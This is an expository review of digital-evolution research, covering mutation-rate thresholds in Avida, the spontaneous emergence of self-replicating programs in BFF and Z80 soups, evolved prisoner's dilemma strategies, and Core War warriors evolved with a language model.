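Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested the prediction in 2001. They started two Avida populations from each of 40 ancestral programs and let them evolve for 1,000 generations, one at 0.5 mutations per copy and the other at 2. Programs that evolved at the lower rate tended to copy themselves faster. The team picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. In each pair, the faster program copied itself at least 50 per cent faster than its partner, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast. The team then put equal numbers of the two programs from each pair into populations of 3,600 and varied the mutation rate.

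Wilke and Adami describe how, in every pair, the faster strain won at low mutation rates and the slower strain drove it to extinction at high ones. The pairs were chosen for their large speed differences, which made this a hard test for the slower strains. The critical rate, at which the winner changed, lay between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per copy.

How the slower programs became robust is less clear. Robustness also increased when genome length was fixed, so they did not need extra unused code, unlike the bloated trees of genetic programming. Wilke and Adami suggest that the programs encoded the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, with more redundancy and fewer highly optimised parts, and that this usually made them slower.

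Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs. Avida gives each program a random starting priority so that the programs do not all try to use the processor at the same moment. They noticed that the original work had used the same set of priorities in every competition between a given pair.

With those priorities, Comas and colleagues largely reproduced the original critical rates. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the critical rate was the same at every population size they tried from 250 to 3,600 programs. When they drew new priorities for every run, the slower strains still won at high mutation rates, but the average critical rate at 3,600 programs rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. One pair's rate fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

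Population size now seemed to matter for some pairs. For one pair, the critical rate rose from 0.5 in populations of 250 to 1.75 in populations of 3,600 or more. But others showed no trend, one showed the opposite trend, and only one result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Comas and colleagues ran each combination only six times and tested mutation rates in steps of 0.5, so the critical rates are rough. The main result of 2001 still looks secure.

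### Fewer than a hundred

Population size has a clearer effect in populations smaller than any Comas and colleagues tested. In *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013) used a genetic algorithm with sequences of 30 characters and a landscape with two peaks. The high peak had a top score of 15, which fell to zero within two changes to the sequence, while the low peak had a top score of 10, which fell to zero over five. They started half of each population on each peak and tested every combination of population size and mutation rate in 2,000 runs of 10,000 generations.

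In populations of 100 sequences, 95 per cent of runs had lost the high peak at an error rate of 1.08 per cent per character, or about 0.32 mutations per copy. At 1.85 per cent, or about 0.56 mutations per copy, 95 per cent had lost the low peak too. These two limits levelled off at about 1.22 and 2.18 per cent in large populations and dropped steeply in populations below 100, which explains why experiments with 250 or more sequences had found little effect of population size.

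Comas and colleagues recorded which strain won within about 50 generations, while Aston and colleagues recorded whether a peak had emptied after 10,000, which gives chance far longer to act. Their algorithm also used crossover, which the Avida competitions did not. Populations did not always move to the flatter peak. At 1.08 per cent, about half of the runs with 100 sequences lost both peaks.

### The slow build-up of harmful mutations

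The error threshold exists even in an infinite population, but small populations can also decay at mutation rates well below it. Suppose the programs with the fewest harmful mutations leave no copies in one generation, by chance. Without crossover or back mutation, nothing can recreate them, and chance can then remove the next-best group too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. The word "ratchet" refers to the fact that each loss is hard to reverse.

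Suppose that a population of 100 programs acquires one new mutation per generation, and that each mutation slows copying by 1 per cent. By the Wright–Fisher formula, one of these mutations would spread through the whole population roughly every 320 generations. After 10,000 generations the programs would copy about 27 per cent more slowly, unless improvements made up for the losses.

Beneficial mutations usually make up for some of the losses, since a program that has become worse has more room to improve. Fitness can then settle at a level where the beneficial mutations that spread through the population offset the harmful ones. But if the population shrinks as its fitness falls, chance has more influence, more harmful mutations spread, and the population can go extinct. Population geneticists call this a mutational meltdown.

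### Robustness to drift

LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, asked whether small populations can evolve some protection against this decay. They reasoned that the dangerous mutations are those with small effects. Even in a small population, selection removes a mutation that halves copying speed, but it can fail to remove one that slows copying by 1 per cent.

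Their mathematical model has two fitness peaks. A population reaches the higher one through n small improvements, each of which chance can later undo. It reaches the other, which is lower by ε, through one large improvement that selection can easily defend. The population size at which the two peaks are equally likely is

N = 1 + (n − 1) · ln(1/κ) / 2ε

where κ is the chance that a mutation is beneficial, divided by the average size of the benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the defensible peak is 1 per cent lower, a population that needs two steps to reach the higher peak will usually be on the lower one if it has fewer than about 230 members. If the climb takes five steps, the figure is about 920.

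LaBar and Adami then evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000, each for 100,000 generations. The ancestor had 50 instructions, and programs averaged 0.1 mutations per copy. Logic tasks earned no reward, so a program could gain fitness only by copying itself in fewer steps. From each population they took the most common program and tested every possible single mutation. To measure robustness to drift, they used each program to found ten new populations of 50 and recorded how much fitness those populations lost over 1,000 generations.

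| Median for the evolved programs | From populations of 100 | From populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness relative to the ancestor | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Mutations with no effect | 40% | 26% |
| Harmful mutations costing under 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Harmful mutations costing 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal mutations | 33% | 37% |
| Fitness lost in the drift test | 1% | 6% |

The programs from small populations were slower, but they kept their fitness much better when drift was strong because they had far fewer of the slightly harmful mutations that drift can spread. The average effect of a mutation was about the same in both groups.

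LaBar and Adami compared programs of equal fitness from the small and large populations. At every fitness level they examined, programs from small populations had fewer slightly harmful mutations. This suggests that the small populations were on different peaks from the large ones, rather than partway up the same peak with fewer small gains to lose.

Another control used small populations in which Avida blocked every harmful mutation. These reached a fitness of 2.05, the same as the large populations, but 19 per cent of their possible mutations were slightly harmful. The programs lost 5 per cent of their fitness in the drift test, which allowed harmful mutations again. Small populations can therefore find the fragile peaks but cannot stay on them when harmful mutations occur.

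This makes the mechanism different from survival of the flattest, in which robust programs spread by outcompeting fragile ones. The small populations kept sliding off fragile fitness peaks until they found one they could hold. Some got there through a beneficial mutation that also changed the effects of later mutations. In 45 of the small populations, but only 13 of the large ones, such a mutation cut the share of harmful but survivable mutations by at least ten percentage points. Every one of these changes also raised the share of lethal mutations, but a lineage can still benefit from this shift because dead programs cannot pass on their mutations.

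Whether small populations evolve robustness to drift depends on the fitness landscape. LaBar and Adami switched off the rewards for logic tasks because few mutations to programs that earn them are slightly harmful, which would have hidden any robustness to drift. Their result shows that small populations can evolve this robustness where both fragile and robust fitness peaks exist, but it doesn't show that every small population of programs will.

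### Sequences, functions and lineages

What counts as survival depends on what has to stay the same. The error threshold concerns an exact sequence, but many mutations leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives the corresponding limit for a function. If a share λ of mutations is harmless and mutations act independently, the condition becomes

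σ · [1 − u(1 − λ)]ᴸ > 1

If 40 per cent of mutations are harmless, the share LaBar and Adami found in their small populations, then 62 per cent of copies of the 80-instruction program keep its function at a 1 per cent error rate. Multiplying 0.62 by the program's twofold advantage gives 1.24, which is above 1, so the function persists even though the original sequence disappears. Under these conditions, a function could survive in programs of up to 115 instructions, compared with 69 for a specific sequence. Harmless mutations raise this limit, but they remove it only if every mutation is harmless.

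A lineage can also lose a sequence and later regain it. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2014) simulated RNA-like strings of 50 letters on a grid, where some strings could copy their neighbours. The mutation rate was raised until 53 per cent of copies contained at least one error. The theory of survival of the flattest predicts a population robust to mutation under these conditions, but the population that evolved had a single master sequence with few working mutants. Its line of descent repeatedly lost that sequence and regained it through back mutation.

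The master survived because it kept producing mutants that performed functions the whole population needed. Some mutants could copy other strings although nothing could copy them, and others tied up strings without copying them. Sequences that Colizzi and Hogeweg had optimised purely for copying speed died out at slightly lower mutation rates. Eigen's model cannot represent this dependence on mutants because its copying rates are fixed.

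A lineage can also persist while its function changes. The lines of descent that led to EQU gained and lost other tasks on the way. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) measure how readily this happens as the chance that an offspring is at least as fit as its parent but performs a different set of tasks. In the 80-instruction example, if a further 10 per cent of mutations changed the function without lowering fitness, this chance would be about 5 per cent per copy.

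Canino-Koning and colleagues evolved Avida populations in constant environments and in environments that changed in mild or harsh cycles. Harsh cycles produced lineages that switched functions most often. Their genomes carried disabled remnants of code from earlier adaptations, and a few mutations could turn one set of tasks into another. But each harsh change killed much of the population and left it with little variety. In entirely new environments, populations from the mild cycles adapted better.

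## Can self-replicating programs arise without a designed ancestor?

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and most Avida experiments also start from a hand-written ancestor. Natural selection cannot produce the first self-replicating program, because it has nothing to act on until something makes copies. The time one takes to arise without a designer depends on how rare such programs are and how quickly undirected change can reach them.

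### Holland's artificial chemistry

In the 1960s, critics of Darwinism argued that random chemical reactions would have needed far longer than the age of the Earth to assemble the first organism. Holland replied in 1976 that the process need not stay random, because simple structures might form early and make complex ones more likely. To show that this could work in principle, he designed an artificial chemistry simple enough to calculate how long each step should take.

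*Artificial Knowledge* (McMullin, 1992) describes this chemistry as a closed loop of atoms of six kinds, one of which represents empty space. Bonds between neighbouring atoms strengthen and weaken at random, and weakly bonded segments swap places. A few short sequences act like enzymes. A copier duplicates any coded string that begins with a matching pattern, and a decoder builds the sequence that such a string describes.

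A complete self-replicating set consists of four enzymes and the four coded strings that describe them. Holland estimated that random movement alone would take about 10⁴³ time steps to assemble one. But a copier and a single coded string should come together after about 400 million steps, and the copier would then fill the world with copies of the string. Once a decoder formed by chance, it would turn the copies into enzyme fragments that lacked only their first atom. A stray 0 in that position would complete a copier, and a stray 1 a decoder. The set would then sustain itself, and selection could start to improve it.

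Holland published no test of this argument. McMullin programmed the chemistry with 10,000 atoms and inserted the first pair instead of waiting for it to form. The coded string never reached more than four copies. In a world of that size, about five other strings match the copier's three-atom pattern by chance, so it often copied the wrong one. A more selective copier produced up to 18 of a possible 250 copies before the string died out. McMullin then filled most of the world with the partly self-replicating set and, in a final test, with the complete one. Both populations died out quickly, the complete set faster than the partial one.

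Holland's calculation had assumed that enzymes would work undisturbed. In McMullin's runs, useless enzymes formed by chance and used up the free atoms. Stray structures also drifted into working enzymes and interrupted them, spoiled their output or broke them up. Holland accepted that he had not allowed for such diversions and thought that a revised model might work. Slowing the random movement would probably protect the complete set, but would also delay the first appearance of anything useful. McMullin suggested looking instead for a world in which long strings could replicate without special machinery. Many programming languages come close to this because they have a copy instruction.

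### Self-replicators among random programs

Core World, the shared memory in which Rasmussen let programs copy code into one another, was also an early attempt to study such origins. Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Coreevolution*, called it a "computational chemistry". Its programs use energy from a local supply as they run. According to Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, a self-replicator of only two instructions, one that copies and one that starts a new process, often took over, but a more complex one that the experimenters added did not.

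In 1996 Andrew Pargellis measured how often self-replicators arise in a system called Amoeba. Some were among the initial random programs. Others arose when mutation improved an imperfect self-replicator that had appeared by chance.

Random search can find self-replicators in Avida, although its designers had assumed it never would. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths. They found 6 self-replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30, or about one in 18 million programs overall. A particular sequence of 15 instructions, the length of one hand-written ancestor, is much harder to find. It turns up once in about 1.7 × 10²¹ random sequences of that length, so a thousand processors that each checked a million sequences per second would need about 50,000 years to find it. But at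 the rate they found for 15 instructions, nearly 100 trillion different programs of that length can replicate, and a random search needs to find only one of them.

A program counted as a replicator if it produced an offspring that could also reproduce, even if the offspring was not identical to it. With mutation switched off, none of the programs with 15 or 30 instructions copied itself exactly, and most produced shorter offspring. LaBar and colleagues call these programs "proto-replicators" because their inexact copying leads to true self-replicators. They make it easier for evolution to start, because only a program that leads to a self-replicator has to arise by chance.

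LaBar and colleagues then tested how well all 170 programs could evolve. Each one founded ten populations of 3,600, in which only faster copying brought an advantage. After 1,000 generations, all but about 3 per cent had at least doubled their fitness. The researchers called the rest "evolutionarily sterile", which may be too strong for some of them, because a program that already copies quickly has less room to improve.

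In a second test, the 58 programs with 15 instructions could also gain running time by performing logic tasks. Each evolved at least one task in at least one of its ten populations. The hand-written ancestor did worst, evolving tasks in only one of its ten populations. Evolution in Avida therefore does not require a designed ancestor, and the hand-written one was a poor starting point for evolving new functions.

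### The soup

LaBar and colleagues tested each random program alone, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let random programs change one another. Their soup starts with 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, or round, the system picks random pairs, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited number of steps and separates the halves. The system changes the programs' bytes but never scores, adds or removes programs.

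The language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. BFF has ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. Because code and data share the same memory, a running program can rewrite itself and its partner.

One self-replicator from the soup, here called X, copies itself over another program, Y, when X comes first in the pair. A read head and a write head both start at X's first byte. X then runs a loop in which the write head moves one place to the left, X copies the byte at the read head to the write head, and the read head moves one place to the right. On the first pass, the write head's move takes it round to the far end of Y. The loop repeats unless the next byte to read is zero. After 64 passes, X has overwritten all of Y with its own bytes in reverse order. X is a palindrome, so the reversed copy is identical to it, and the pair now consists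 of two copies of X. If Y had come first, its code would have run first and might have destroyed X.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had no reliable way to recognise a self-replicator directly, so they looked for signs that one had taken over. Their measure, called high-order entropy, is

H − K / n

Here H is the entropy per byte, which depends only on how common each byte value is. K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes in it. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team used the soup's compressed size instead. A random soup has 8 bits of entropy per byte and does not compress, so the measure is about 0. If the soup consists of copies of one program in which 16 byte values are equally common, H is 4 and the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 4.

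In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, the measure jumped within 16,000 epochs as self-replicators took over. A single self-replicator often fails to spread. When the team added a hand-written one to a random soup, self-replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs.

The team concluded that most self-replicators arose from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting programs or random mutation. When no self-replicator was added, self-replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few takeovers could have come from the starting programs. Takeovers happened about as often with mutation switched off.

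Whether self-replicators arise also depends on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs. Runs in SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts and then may jump, never did, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ self-replicator the team could write is 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte self-replicator, but its runs never made the transition either. In both SUBLEQ and the variant, a hand-written self-replicator often took over when the team inserted one. The obstacle therefore seems to be the appearance of the first self-replicator, which should be less likely when the shortest possible one is long.

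### The 2026 correction

For a takeover to happen, a self-replicator has to appear and then spread. The 2024 measure could not separate these two steps. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues at Google, a team that shared two members with the earlier one, separated them in *BFF* with a direct test. The test runs a program beside random bytes, then runs its offspring beside new random bytes, and continues for five rounds. It does this nine times. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes recur in at least three of the nine final results.

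Knierim and colleagues counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one self-replicator. Each interaction in the soup changes two programs and so counts as two tests.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes before a takeover | 1.7 million |
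| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the programs are 64 bytes long. In the dialect the team mainly used, bytes in the program set the starting positions of the two heads. Heads that start 64 places apart point to corresponding positions in the two programs, so they are ready to copy one program onto the other.

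The soup needed about 53 times as many programs as the best distribution. Knierim and colleagues report a ratio of about 25, which fits a comparison with the soup's 2.5 million interactions. They conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search.

Interaction may still contribute, despite this result. The soup starts with all byte values equally likely, and self-replicators appeared in it about six times as fast as they did when sampling from that same distribution. Sampling also replaces every byte at once, while an early interaction in the soup changes only 1 to 2 per cent of them. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested mutating existing programs, 2 per cent of bytes at a time. This took about 200 million tests with equally likely values, 40 times as many as the soup. It took 10 million with the soup's own byte proportions and 520,000 with the best distribution.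 Random mutation therefore needed fewer tests than the soup only when an experimenter who knew the language chose the byte distribution well.

Interaction is indispensable for spread. If programs mutate separately, a self-replicator among them has nothing to overwrite and remains a single program.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-replicators had to be assembled from parts already built in the soup. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces of code through more than a set number of successive copying steps, or from more than a set number of sources. Self-replicators still appeared but no longer took over, and the tightest limits slowed their appearance somewhat. When the rules banned all copying, so that programs could only add 1 to a byte or subtract 1 from it, a self-replicator still appeared within 50 million epochs in 40 per cent of runs. The first self-replicators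 in BFF do not depend on separate parts joining, which Barricelli had thought necessary for evolution to begin.

The 40 per cent figure from 2024 is still valid as a measure of takeover. A run of 16,000 epochs produces roughly 2 billion altered programs, far more than the 5 million in the table, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. In the 2026 dialect, the copy instruction also moves the read head, which allows a shorter copying loop.

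### When programs also have tasks

The only ability that benefits BFF programs is copying. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with random programs that can also benefit from solving problems. There are 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They occupy 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells with its own polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops.

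Before a program can interact, the system tests it on three inputs. The program then interacts with a probability of 0.3 if it failed, or 1 minus a penalty for the time it took if it passed. As in BFF, an interaction joins two programs, runs them and separates them. The test therefore affects only how often a program gets a chance to copy itself.

The first self-replicators to spread were chains of load and push instructions, which copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole program. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Programs built around LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. An LDIR self-replicator can fit in four bytes, which leaves 28 for the task.

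Even when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, LDIR programs took over because they are more robust than load–push chains. A random mutation hits the copying code of a four-byte version only one time in eight, while every byte of a load–push chain is copying code. But the tasks made the takeover considerably faster, since a compact program has room for code that makes it interact more often. The comparison probably understates this effect, because every program in the runs without tasks interacted with a probability of 1, which should have sped up evolution there.

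Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs instead evolved loops around LDD, which copies one byte at a time. In runs with tasks, these loops consistently replaced the chains, though much more slowly than LDIR had. In runs without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

The time penalty had a side effect in a minority of runs. The system puts the input in a register during a test but sets that register to zero during an interaction, when programs have a chance to copy themselves. In those runs, programs evolved to stop early only when the register was not zero, which saved time during tests without cutting interactions short.

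Isolated populations failed on the hard tasks. In the standard set-up, 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population instead of from neighbouring cells. With no such mixing, the niches solved only linear polynomials, and with 50 per cent mixing they solved fewer hard tasks than with 5 per cent. Even when Cicala and colleagues gave all 524,288 programs the same task, repeating this for each task in turn, they got solutions to at most 15 of the simplest tasks, so small population size does not explain the failure. Giving partial credit for outputs close to the right number did not help, perhaps because a program can produce nearly the right number with code that is nothing like a solution.

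As with EQU in Avida, solutions to simpler tasks served as starting points for harder ones. Cicala and colleagues recorded which solved niche had most recently passed material to each lineage, and used a common route through the niches as a training sequence for the whole population. This sequence, which ran from 2n through n² + n and 2n² + n to cubic polynomials, worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that went from n to n² to n³.

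Programs solved fewer of the hard tasks when they had to evolve their own copying code than in a control version, where an outside routine copied one program exactly over the other and programs could use all 32 bytes for the task. However, lineages in the control version reached each task from a narrower range of niches.

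## Where does competition between evolving programs lead?

When programs compete with one another, a program's fitness depends on which others are present, and selection keeps changing that mix. Opponents can therefore become harder to beat, whereas a fixed task, such as calculating a polynomial, stays equally hard however many programs can do it. Competition can lead to an arms race, in which each new type beats all the earlier ones. It can also lead to a cycle, in which old types become successful again, or a standstill, in which no variant does better than the types already there.

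### Three strategies in a circle

Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each win adds 1 to a strategy's growth rate and each loss subtracts 1. If a, b and c are the three shares of the population, A grows at the rate b − c, B at c − a and C at a − b. The average growth rate is always zero, so the replicator equation for A is

da/dt = a(b − c)

With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the growth rates are 0.1 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. C, the rarest strategy, grows fastest because it beats A, the most common. As C spreads, A declines, which lets B recover, and B then drives C down. The product of the three shares never changes, so the population repeats the same cycle for ever.

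If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the loops shrink until each strategy holds a steady third of the population. If a loss subtracts more, the loops widen and one strategy eventually dies out. If A dies out, nothing is left that beats B, so B eliminates C. In a finite population, drift can also eliminate a strategy, even when wins and losses balance.

An arms race needs a supply of new strategies that beat both earlier and current ones. Even with such a supply, an arms race may not happen. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments with digital predators and prey in which populations moved between strategies that differed in behavior but were about equally complex.

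An experimenter can't distinguish these outcomes using scores from inside the population. In the example, the average score is zero at every point of the loop, and it would also be zero in an arms race, since every win is another program's loss. Biologists call this situation the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. To detect progress, the experimenter has to test the programs against opponents from outside the population.

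### Axelrod's evolving strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other has done. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments of this repeated game. Both were won by tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move.

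Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then used Holland's genetic algorithm to evolve strategies from random ones. Each strategy was a string of 70 genes. Of these, 64 gave the response to each possible history of the two players' last three moves, and the other six specified an imaginary history for the start of the game. Populations of 20 strategies evolved for 50 generations, playing games of 151 moves against eight tournament entries that Axelrod had picked to represent the field.

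Most of the 40 runs produced something close to tit for tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95 per cent of the time. In 11 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit for tat. It defected on the first move, used the reply to work out whether it could exploit the opponent, and switched to cooperating if it couldn't. Without crossover, only 5 of 40 runs produced strategies this good. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, because they had adapted to a fixed set of opponents. If their success had changed the mix of opponents, the one they exploited would have become rare.

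In ten further runs, the strategies played one another instead. Cooperation fell at first because few of the random strategies responded to what their opponents did, and defecting is the best choice against a player that does not respond. After ten or twenty generations, strategies that reciprocated cooperation began to spread, and average scores rose again.

Very few tit-for-tat players are needed to start the recovery. One tit-for-tat player among 19 constant defectors averages 150 points a game, slightly less than the defectors' 151.2. If there are two tit-for-tat players, each scores 453 against the other, which raises their average to about 166, while the defectors stay near 151.

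Cooperation may be partly due to the limits on these strategies. If both players know which move is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate on it. That removes the reason to cooperate on the move before, and so on back to the first. Strategies that remember only three moves can't identify move 151 as the last. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to restrictions of this kind. In Nachbar's own simulations, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually wiped it out. But Lindgren, in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, reports that evolution usually avoids universal defection in the finite game when the players are spread out in space.

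### Lindgren's model

The Swedish physicist Kristian Lindgren had earlier removed the fixed memory length. In his model, published in 1991, every strategy plays every other, and successful strategies leave more copies. Players sometimes make mistakes. Arthur explains in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications* that a mutation can give a strategy a longer memory.

The simplest strategies have two symbols, which give the responses to an opponent's defection and cooperation. With 0 for defect and 1 for cooperate, tit for tat is 01, constant defection is 00 and constant cooperation is 11. Each extra move of memory doubles the string, up to a limit of five moves and 32 symbols. Lindgren used three kinds of mutation:

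- A point mutation flips one symbol.
- A duplication appends a copy of the string to itself, which adds one move of memory.
- A split keeps one half of the string and discards the other.

Duplication does not change behaviour. Tit for tat becomes 0101, which has one half for each move the player could have made last, and the two halves are identical. Later point mutations can make them differ. Flipping the first two symbols gives 1001, known as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1.

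This extra memory helps when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long game, they average 2.25 points a move instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, both defect on the next move, score badly, and return to cooperation on the move after that. Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits constant cooperators, because an accidental defection against them earns 5 points and it then keeps defecting. According to *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, this prevents constant cooperators from becoming common, which would allow defectors to spread.

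Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to a constant defector. It alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also average 3 each when they make no mistakes, and slightly less when they do. A strategy that waited for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again would hold the defector to 7 points every three rounds, or 2.33 on average. It would have to remember both players' moves for two rounds, which is a memory of four in Lindgren's model.

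In Lindgren's populations, certain strategies dominated for long stable periods and then were suddenly replaced by others. *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (Shannon, 1998) found this pattern across a wide range of settings. It disappeared when there was no adaptation, so drift alone does not produce it.

### Why stable periods end

Drift can still open a population to a strategy that could not invade it before. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how this works when players make no mistakes. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a constant cooperator does as well as everyone else, so its share can drift upwards. A constant defector cannot invade tit for tat, but it does very well against constant cooperators.

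In Axelrod's 151-move game, a defector scores 755 against a constant cooperator and 155 against tit for tat, while the residents score 453 against one another. If q is the share of constant cooperators, a rare defector does better than the residents when

755q + 155(1 − q) > 453

which means q must exceed about 0.497. Until then every game looks the same, because everyone cooperates. Once constant cooperators make up half the population, defectors can spread and cooperation collapses. An observer who recorded only scores would see a long calm and then a crash with no visible cause.

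García and van Veelen had proved earlier that some such route leads out of every equilibrium in the repeated game, however sophisticated the strategies. In their simulations, which put no limit on the size of a strategy, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found cycles in a much simpler model, whose only strategies were tit for tat, constant cooperation and constant defection. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, showed that even strategies that depend only on the previous round can make cooperation rise and fall chaotically.

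Mistakes change the argument because they expose differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can resist all rare mutants if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for tat doesn't meet this condition. When mistakes occur, constant cooperators do better than tit for tat in a tit-for-tat population because they don't retaliate, so they spread by selection instead of drift. But mistakes can stop other equilibria from breaking down through neutral drift. Lindgren's players made mistakes, so some of the stable periods in that model probably ended because a new strategy did better against the residents.

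### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Core War offers far more possible strategies than the prisoner's dilemma. Players write programs, called warriors, in a simple assembly language, and the game puts them in a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and the game terminates any process that reaches an invalid instruction. Some warriors write such instructions across the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

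In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, to evolve warriors. They gave it a manual for the game and a warrior to improve, but no battle results.

The algorithm starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior to defeat all the earlier ones together. Earlier champions never change. Each battle has one point per warrior, and these points are spread evenly over the length of the battle. At each moment, only the warriors still running share the points. In a duel where one warrior dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

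Within each round, the algorithm keeps an archive of warriors in a grid, arranged by how many processes each warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses. The algorithm picks a warrior from the archive at random, has the model modify it, and tests the result. The new warrior enters its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant scored lower. Weak warriors with unusual behaviour therefore stay in the archive and can be modified later. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

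They first ran single rounds, each against one of 294 warriors written by people.

| Warriors tested | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One, written by the model without evolution (average) | 1.7% |
| The best of eight such attempts for each opponent | 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists together | 89.1%, or 96.3% with ties |
| One evolved specialist (average) | 27.9% with ties |

Each opponent had a specialist evolved to beat it, so the 96.3 per cent mainly shows that the search usually succeeds. The 27.9 per cent shows how little that success carried over to other opponents, as with the exploiters in Axelrod's runs.

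Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human-written warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of the 317. One of the strongest champions, which they chose as an example, defeated 80 per cent.

The champions also formed 77 per cent fewer cycles in runs where each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions than in runs where it faced only the latest one. A cycle is three warriors of which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The rule should largely produce this reduction, because no cycle could exist if every champion beat all its predecessors one on one. The remaining cycles reflect imperfect search and the fact that a warrior can win a battle among many warriors but lose one on one. The reduction is evidence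 that facing old opponents prevents cycles, but it does not show that Core War favours steady progress when warriors face only the latest champion.

### Why the champions became alike

Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against the human warriors. Over the rounds, these scores changed less and less within a run and became more similar across the 96 runs. The code did not converge, as measured by embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. The embeddings did contain some information about what the code did, since a simple statistical model could use them to predict 44 per cent of the variation in how many opponents a warrior could handle.

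One explanation is that each round changes the task less than the last, since the newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10. Kumar and colleagues accept this as part of the reason for convergence within a run. It doesn't explain why runs with different starting points approach one another, because a slowing search could just as well leave them far apart. Nor does it explain why the champions became more general, since this happened even when each warrior faced only the latest champion.

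Kumar and colleagues suggest that the runs converge towards one general-purpose behaviour, much as insects and mammals evolved eyes separately. The archives offer some support for this. Warriors that started many processes tended to score best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every one of them. But the convergence is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. Based on the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

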